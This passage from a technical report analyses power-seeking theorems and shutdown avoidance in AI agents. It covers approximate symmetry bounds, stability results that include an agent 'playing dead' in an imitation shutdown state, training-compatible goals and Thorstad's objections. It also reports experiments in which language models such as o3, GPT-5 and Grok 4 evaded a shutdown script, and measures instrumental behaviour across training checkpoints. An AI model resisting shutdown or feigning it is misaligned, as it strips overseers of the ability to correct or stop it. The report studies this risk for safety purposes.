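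The last row also shows that two definitions of a perfectly patient agent give different results. Turner and colleagues define optimality at $\gamma=1$ as the limit of what is optimal at lower discount rates. A majority of permutations strictly favour refusal at every lower discount rate, and under this definition two-thirds still do at $\gamma=1$. Their average-optimal policies instead maximise long-run average reward, and by that standard accepting is as good as refusing under every permutation. They leave the connection between average optimality and optimality near $\gamma=1$ to future work.

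Orbit results measure how many reward functions favour an option, not how strongly they favour it. In the introduction to his thesis, Turner writes that a greater proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. That fits a growing number of lasting states, since the share of reward functions favouring refusal is $n/(n+1)$. It does not fit a longer shutdown, which raises the stake without changing the share.

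If there is a small chance that the restart fails, two-thirds of the permutations in the example again strictly favour refusing shutdown, even for average reward. When the agent stays off for ever with probability $q$, refusing gains $q(M-r)$. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0 and $q=0.001$, the gain in those cases is only 0.01 or 0.005 per step.

Changes to the environment during shutdown may matter more. Suppose three lasting rooms have different rewards, and one of them closes for good while the agent is off. An agent that maximises average reward loses by accepting shutdown if the closed room was the best one, which happens in a third of the permutations of the rewards. In the rest, it is indifferent. The loss doesn't depend on how long the shutdown lasts, provided the room closes during it.

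When resisting shutdown carries a penalty, the size of the gain determines whether resisting is worthwhile. Suppose the rewards are again 10, 5 and 0, there are two lasting rooms, and resisting lowers the discounted average reward by 1. If shutdown is permanent, resisting gains 5 or 10 before the penalty whenever shutdown doesn't have the highest reward, so four of the six assignments still favour it. For a ten-step shutdown at $\gamma=0.99$, the gains are about 0.48 and 0.96. Both are smaller than the penalty, so all six assignments favour accepting shutdown.

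## Small changes, and agents trained under different dynamics

The copy condition requires one permutation to match the transitions exactly at every date, and few real environments are that symmetric. Turner and colleagues left approximate symmetry to future work, but the pairing proof still gives a weaker result when the match is only close. Derivations and calculations without a named source are again this report's own.

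### When the symmetry is only approximate

Start with a reference environment, fixed or changing, that has the exact symmetry. Let $\bar T_i$ be its transition function $i$ steps after the decision and $T_i$ the real one, and suppose that for every state and action

$$\sum_{s'}\big|T_i(s'\mid s,a)-\bar T_i(s'\mid s,a)\big|\;\le\;d_i .$$

For example, shifting a probability of 0.0005 from one next state to another makes this sum 0.001.

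Now run the same policy in both environments, and let $\delta_k$ be the summed absolute difference between the two distributions over states after $k$ steps. A further step cannot enlarge the existing difference and adds at most $d_k$, so $\delta_k\le d_0+\dots+d_{k-1}$. The normalised visit distributions therefore differ by at most

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k}\gamma^k\sum_{i<k}d_i\;=\;\sum_{i\ge0}\gamma^{i+1}d_i\;=:\;e .$$

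With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's normalised value changes by at most $e/2$, because the total probability gained by some states equals the total lost by others.

Let $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ be the reference versions of the option sets $A$ and $B$, with $\phi$ mapping $\bar A$ into $\bar B$. Using normalised values throughout, the pairing proof becomes

$$M_B(\mathbf{Pu})\ge M_{\bar B}(\mathbf{Pu})-\tfrac e2\ge M_{\bar A}(\mathbf u)-\tfrac e2\ge M_A(\mathbf u)-e,$$

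$$M_A(\mathbf{Pu})\le M_{\bar A}(\mathbf{Pu})+\tfrac e2\le M_{\bar B}(\mathbf u)+\tfrac e2\le M_B(\mathbf u)+e .$$

If $\mathbf u$ favours $A$ by more than $2e$, the permuted reward function strictly favours $B$. So in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour $B$ as favour $A$ by more than $2e$. If a reward function favours $A$ by $2e$ or less, its permuted version may not favour $B$.

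The required margin $2e$ depends on how the discrepancy develops and on how patient the agent is.

| Discrepancy $d_i$ | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 at every date | 0.018 | 0.198 | no guarantee |
| starts at 0.001 and shrinks by a tenth each step | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| grows by 0.001 each step | 0.162 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

No option can beat another by more than 1, so a margin above 1 guarantees nothing. A constant discrepancy of 0.001 gives a margin of 1.998 at $\gamma=0.999$. If the discrepancies have a finite sum $D$, the margin never exceeds $2D$, however close $\gamma$ is to 1.

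In the one-room/two-room example with equal halls and uniform room rewards, about 93% of the reward functions that favour left do so by more than 0.018 at $\gamma=0.9$. At $\gamma=0.99$, only about 51% of them do so by more than 0.198.

Small asymmetries can reverse an orbit. Suppose that at each step, an agent in either right-hand room has a 1 in 2,000 chance of slipping into the other. At $\gamma=0.99$, the room it chose accounts for about 95.5% of its discounted time in the two rooms. With rewards of 1, 0.97 and 0, left is optimal in four of the six assignments, because when $L$ has reward 0.97, right is worth only 0.955. But left's advantage is never more than 0.074, which is well within the margin.

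The ordering of states by POWER is easier to preserve because POWER is an average. A state's POWER changes by at most $e/(2\gamma)$, so two states keep their order if their POWER differed by more than $e/\gamma$ in the reference environment. The two halls differ in POWER by 1/6, so with a constant discrepancy of 0.001, the right hall keeps the higher POWER at every discount rate up to about 0.994.

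### From a tested environment to a similar one

Developers face a related problem when they test an agent in one environment and deploy it in another. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that shuts down in one MDP will also shut down in a similar one. They call some states safe, such as shutdown, and assume the agent can't leave them. An MDP is $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe if every policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal takes at most $N$ steps on average to reach a safe state, wherever it starts.

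To compare MDPs, they use a bisimulation metric. Two states are close if each action gives similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close. For $s_1$ in one MDP and $s_2$ in the other, the distance satisfies

$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big\{c_R\,\big|R_1(s_1,a)-R_2(s_2,a)\big|+c_T\,W_d\big(P_1(s_1,a),P_2(s_2,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the transition probabilities and $c_R+c_T=1$. The Wasserstein distance $W_d$ is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other, when moving probability between two states costs the distance between them. Although $d$ appears on both sides, exactly one function satisfies the equation. To get the distance between two MDPs, match each state with its closest counterpart in the other MDP and take the worst match.

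Their Theorem 5.7 states that for every $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe MDP there is some $\delta>0$ such that any MDP closer than $\delta$ to it is $(N+1,\varepsilon/2)$-safe, provided that the second MDP's safe states are more than $\sqrt\delta$ away from every other state. Near-optimal agents then take at most one step longer on average to shut down. The proof matches the states of the two MDPs, shows that their transition probabilities are nearly equal, and uses the fact that small changes in these probabilities barely change the expected time to shutdown.

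Theorem 5.10 shows why isolation matters. Gunter and colleagues add a state that resembles shutdown but has one action that gives a tiny reward $\delta$ and lets the agent escape with probability $\delta$, then redirect every route into shutdown to this imitation. The new MDP can be arbitrarily close to the old one, yet near-optimal agents never shut down permanently. Instead, the agents enter the imitation state, wait, escape and carry on, which the paper calls "playing dead".

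The imitation is a temporary shutdown of random length. For $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.001$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula in the proof puts it less than 0.01 away from real shutdown, and an agent trying to leave would wait 1,000 steps on average. The agent in this construction doesn't choose the imitation over real shutdown, since no route to real shutdown remains.

Gunter and colleagues list several limits on what the stability theorem can tell us:

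- The permitted change may be too small to be useful.
- An agent may resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe.
- Adding a $1/N$ chance of shutdown to every transition makes any MDP safe by their definition, with an expected wait of at most $N$ steps, but nobody would regard this as an adequate safety measure.
- Computing the metric is expensive. The running time grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states, or the square if transitions are deterministic.

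The second result applies to a fixed policy, such as a language model after training. A state consists of the model's internal representation of its input (an embedding) and facts about the world that the model can't observe. The actions are the tokens it can produce. The size of a change, $\|\delta\mathcal M\|$, combines the changes in transition probabilities with the shifts in the embeddings, which are weighted by how sharply the model's output can respond to them.

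Let $\lambda$ be the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the model can still reach a safe state. A value near 1 means that it can spend a long time among those states. Theorem 6.5 states that for sufficiently small changes, the probability of eventually reaching safety falls by less than

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big(1+\frac1{1-\lambda}\Big)\,|S_{\mathrm{safe}}|\;\|\delta\mathcal M\| .$$

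The probability can't fall suddenly, but it can jump up, because even a tiny chance of leaving a previously inescapable unsafe state eventually leads out of it. With $\lambda=0.99$ and one safe state, the factor multiplying $\|\delta\mathcal M\|$ is 10,100. We can reduce it to $\frac{1}{2(1-\lambda)}$, or 50, because the model visits any one of these states at most $1/(1-\lambda)$ times on average, and each visit lowers the probability by at most half the summed change in that state's transition probabilities.

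This result also has practical limits. The model's output may be so sensitive to its input that the bound permits only tiny changes. A more capable model may also better distinguish tests from deployment, which moves its embeddings of the two further apart. Gunter and colleagues note that developers can at least measure this separation.

Both theorems compare two fixed MDPs, not one environment that keeps changing. Gunter and colleagues suggest including an agent's changing memory or weights in the state, but this requires a separate copy of each state for every possible setting of the memory or weights.

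For a fixed policy, we can handle continuing drift directly by setting a deadline. Let $d_i$ now bound the summed difference between the next-state distributions that the policy produces in the real and reference environments at date $i$. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the agent is still running then in the real environment. The probability of shutdown by date $n$ falls by at most

$$\frac12\sum_{i<n}d_i\,q_i .$$

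The bound follows from replacing the reference transitions with the real ones one date at a time. Each replacement matters only if the agent is still running, in which case it changes the probability of shutdown by at most $d_i/2$. With $d_i=0.001$, the probability of shutdown within 100 steps falls by at most 0.05. The bound doesn't require isolated safe states, because redirecting a route from shutdown to an imitation makes $d_i$ large.

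### Goals that training leaves open

These stability results assume that we know either the agent's reward function or its policy. After training, we may know only how the agent behaved in the situations it encountered. Suppose an agent trains in the one-room/two-room example while the door to $R_2$ is closed, and it learns to go left. If the halls have equal rewards, we can infer that it prefers $L$ to $R_1$, but we learn nothing about how it values $R_2$. With independent uniform rewards, going right is optimal with probability 1/3 once the door opens. With $k$ closed rooms on the right instead of one, the probability would be $k/(k+2)$, or 0.8 for eight rooms. More training with the doors closed would not change these probabilities.

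Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, develop this idea for shutdown. They assume that a trained agent learns a goal in the form of a reward function, which may differ from the training reward. Its training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which its actions in the training states are optimal. They also assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal in this set.

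One of their examples is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent could therefore have learned either to reach the coin or to reach the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

In Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown setting, the agent arrives in a new state and can shut down or do something else. It can't return to any training state, and no rewards are negative. Their proof swaps the reward $r$ of the shutdown state with the reward $r'$ of a state that the agent can keep revisiting. Let $V$ be the expected discounted number of visits to the second state, where a visit on the next step counts as 1. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once, so shutdown can be optimal only if $r\ge r'V$. If this holds and $V>1$, then after the swap the second state is worth $rV$, which is more than the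 new shutdown reward $r'$ (unless both rewards are zero).

Each such state gives a different swap, as in the earlier argument about permanent shutdown. With $n$ of these states, Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. A higher $\gamma$ makes the agent more patient and increases $n$. A room where the agent can stay permanently qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps at $\gamma=0.9$, or within 459 steps at $\gamma=0.99$.

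The swaps must also produce goals that are still compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar argue that these goals are compatible because swapping the rewards of unvisited states doesn't change the rewards the agent received during training. But if the agent could have reached those states during training and didn't, the swap can change which behavior was optimal there.

For example, suppose the agent spent all its training in one state, although it could have moved to the new state at any time. From the new state, it can shut down or enter a permanent room. At $\gamma=0.9$, five assignments of the rewards 5, 1, 0 and 0 make staying in the training state optimal.

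| Training state | New state | Shutdown | Room | Best choice in the new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | shutdown |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | room |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | shutdown |

The example meets the theorem's stated conditions, yet two of the five strictly favour shutdown and only one favours the room. Swapping the last two rewards in the bottom row would make the room so attractive that the agent should have left during training.

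A change in the transition function removes this problem. If the door to the new state was closed during training and opened afterwards, all 12 assignments are training-compatible. Six favour the room, four favour shutdown and two are ties. So the swap argument works when the agent could not have reached the new states during training, which may be the case because the dynamics have since changed.

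The result also holds if the dynamics drift after training. The proof requires only $V>1$, so a room that the agent can enter at once and occupy for two steps is enough, even if it then closes forever. This depends on the assumptions that shutdown gives a reward only once and that no reward is negative, so staying active never incurs a penalty. Gunter and colleagues describe an earlier design by Martin and colleagues in which shutdown gives zero reward and everything else gives a negative reward. An optimal agent with those rewards shuts down as soon as it can.

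### Learners that converge

Krakovna and Kramar consider the agent after it has learned a goal. Turner and Tadepalli also consider what happens while a decision procedure is still running. Let $f_t(X\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the procedure chooses from $X$ after $t$ steps. Suppose that $f_t(X\mid\theta)$ converges to a limit $f(X\mid\theta)$ for each parameter $\theta$, and that $f$ has the $n$-fold tendency towards $B$. They conjecture that under mild conditions, $f_t$ has the same tendency from some finite time onwards. Their example is value iteration, which repeatedly updates estimates of how good each state is. In a fixed MDP, the effect of the initial estimates fades and the procedure finds an optimal policy.

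The conjecture is true for any single orbit without ties in the limit. An orbit has finitely many members, so after some time $f_t$ agrees with every strict preference of $f$. The conjecture can fail when there are ties, because $f_t$ may slightly favour $A$ at every finite time even if the limit $f$ favours neither $A$ nor $B$. The $n$-fold tendency still appears eventually if the members for which $f$ strictly favours $B$ outnumber the rest by at least $n$ to 1.

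Different orbits may take different lengths of time to converge, with no upper limit. Suppose a learner in the example overestimates the reward of $L$ by $1/t$, and the three rooms all have different rewards. Its choices converge to the optimal ones, so in the limit it has the two-fold tendency to go right. But at every finite $t$, some orbits have their top two rewards less than $1/t$ apart, and in those the learner goes left in at least four of the six assignments. The conjecture's mild conditions would have to rule this out, perhaps by requiring a minimum gap between rewards.

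If the drift continues, we can no longer assume that $f_t$ converges. Suppose the entrance to $R_2$ keeps moving between the right hall and the left, and a learner always chooses what would be optimal if the current layout lasted. In the two assignments where $R_2$ has the highest reward, the learner switches halls every time the entrance moves, so its choice never settles. At any time, the learner chooses the hall with the entrance in four of the six assignments.

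A tendency can still exist at each date, since the counting theorem applies to $f_t$ directly if we can show that it is retargetable. Alternatively, we can show that the learner stays close to a moving target. For value iteration with one update per step, rewards between 0 and 1 and transitions that change by at most $d$ per step, the estimates eventually lag behind the current snapshot's optimal values by at most

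$$\frac{\gamma d}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

on a scale from 0 to 1. With $d=0.001$, the limit is 0.045 at $\gamma=0.9$. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 4.95, which guarantees nothing.

### Predicting what an agent will do

All these results count or compare possible goals. Thorstad also argues that the theorems support the wrong premise. The conclusion that AI might permanently disempower humanity requires showing that many agents would pursue power to that extent. A tendency to avoid shutdown explains why such an agent would be hard to stop, but not why it would want to disempower anyone. Power in Turner's sense is also compatible with benign goals, such as saving the whales.

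In Thorstad's second objection, which he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states replaces the shutdown state. The agent can move among these states but never leave the network. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available elsewhere, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. With independent uniform rewards and three permanent rooms outside, a Dreamland of 27 states contains the best state with probability 0.9.

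Thorstad sees two possible responses. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to contain them. If agents would treat its states as nearly identical, counting states does not predict what they will do. A defender of the theorems can count only differences that matter under plausible goals, but must then justify that choice separately. Drift makes containment harder in practice, because Dreamland contains an agent only if no exit ever opens.

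In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) challenges Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Adding more bad options, such as using the snake to scare children, barely changes that. Thorstad argues that leading AI models similarly learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones, so training does constrain what they do in states they haven't visited.

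We can measure how much this matters. Suppose that whenever a goal favours shutdown, each of its $n$ swapped versions is at least $q$ times as likely as the original. The probability that the agent strictly favours shutdown is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1+nq}.$$

Krakovna and Kramar set $q=1$. If training makes each swapped goal a thousand times less likely than the original, it takes a thousand alternatives to bring this limit down to one half. Thorstad's snake example suggests that $q$ may also shrink as the number of bad options grows, because one general lesson rules them all out. Even a large $n$ would then guarantee little.

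Tarsney gives the best reply, in response to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. His symmetric distribution expresses ignorance about an agent's goals, not how training selects them, so he needs two more premises to reach a warning about real systems. The first is that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goals. The second is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before deployment, that training has produced the values they wanted. Given these premises, if most goals favour seeking power, developers should not be extremely confident that their agent won't seek it.

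This reply answers the objection about permutations by treating the count as a starting point that evidence can change. In the three-room example, the initial odds are 2 to 1 in favour of right. If the agent's behaviour in training is 100 times more likely for an agent that prefers left, the odds become 50 to 1 in favour of left. The disagreement is then about how strong the evidence is. Behaviour behind closed doors can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same actions there, unless the agent has learned something more general. Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether such agents will be difficult to align.

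### Evidence from trained models

Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) changed the rules while language models were working. Thirteen models solved maths problems, running a command to request each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next time they ran the command, it would start a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, avoided shutdown and kept working on the problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

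An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. In a follow-up by a Google DeepMind team, three leading models stopped resisting once they were told exactly how to comply, or why they were being shut down. Thorstad concludes that such resistance exists, but that one task without serious harm provides little evidence about catastrophic situations. The results show that a model's response to the same change in dynamics can depend heavily on how people describe it.

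In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model. The first came after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and the second after training on preferences between answers. The other 14 came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to problems in areas such as maths and coding.

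Each checkpoint answered the same 76 questions from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark covering behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-replicating and deceiving people. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour.

| Checkpoint | Answers showing instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| after supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| after preference training | 38.2% |
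| RLVR step 200 (peak) | 46.1% |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% |
| RLVR step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| final RLVR version | 11.8% |

Between the first and last checkpoints, 13 questions stopped producing instrumental behaviour and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The paper's tests on the continuous scores also indicate a decline, although the p-values are 0.015 and 0.03 in its abstract but 0.009 and 0.02 in its main text. The rate also fell in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% in the final version. The researchers did not test that model's intermediate checkpoints.

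The exact rates are uncertain because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 68.75% of answers on average. Agreement was 55.3% at the peak and 88.2% for the final version. Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether overtly harmful wording in some questions could explain the pattern, and found that differences in framing accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores. They caution that a lower score could mean that the model has different internal goals or merely that it is less likely to express them, and that the result doesn't show that RLVR makes models safe.

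The study is evidence against the prediction that more reinforcement learning always produces more instrumental behaviour. It doesn't test an orbit tendency, which would require training many models on permuted versions of the same rewards and comparing their behaviour. It also shows the risk of drawing conclusions from one point in training. A researcher who stopped at step 200 would have concluded that RLVR increased the behaviour, but the final version showed the opposite.
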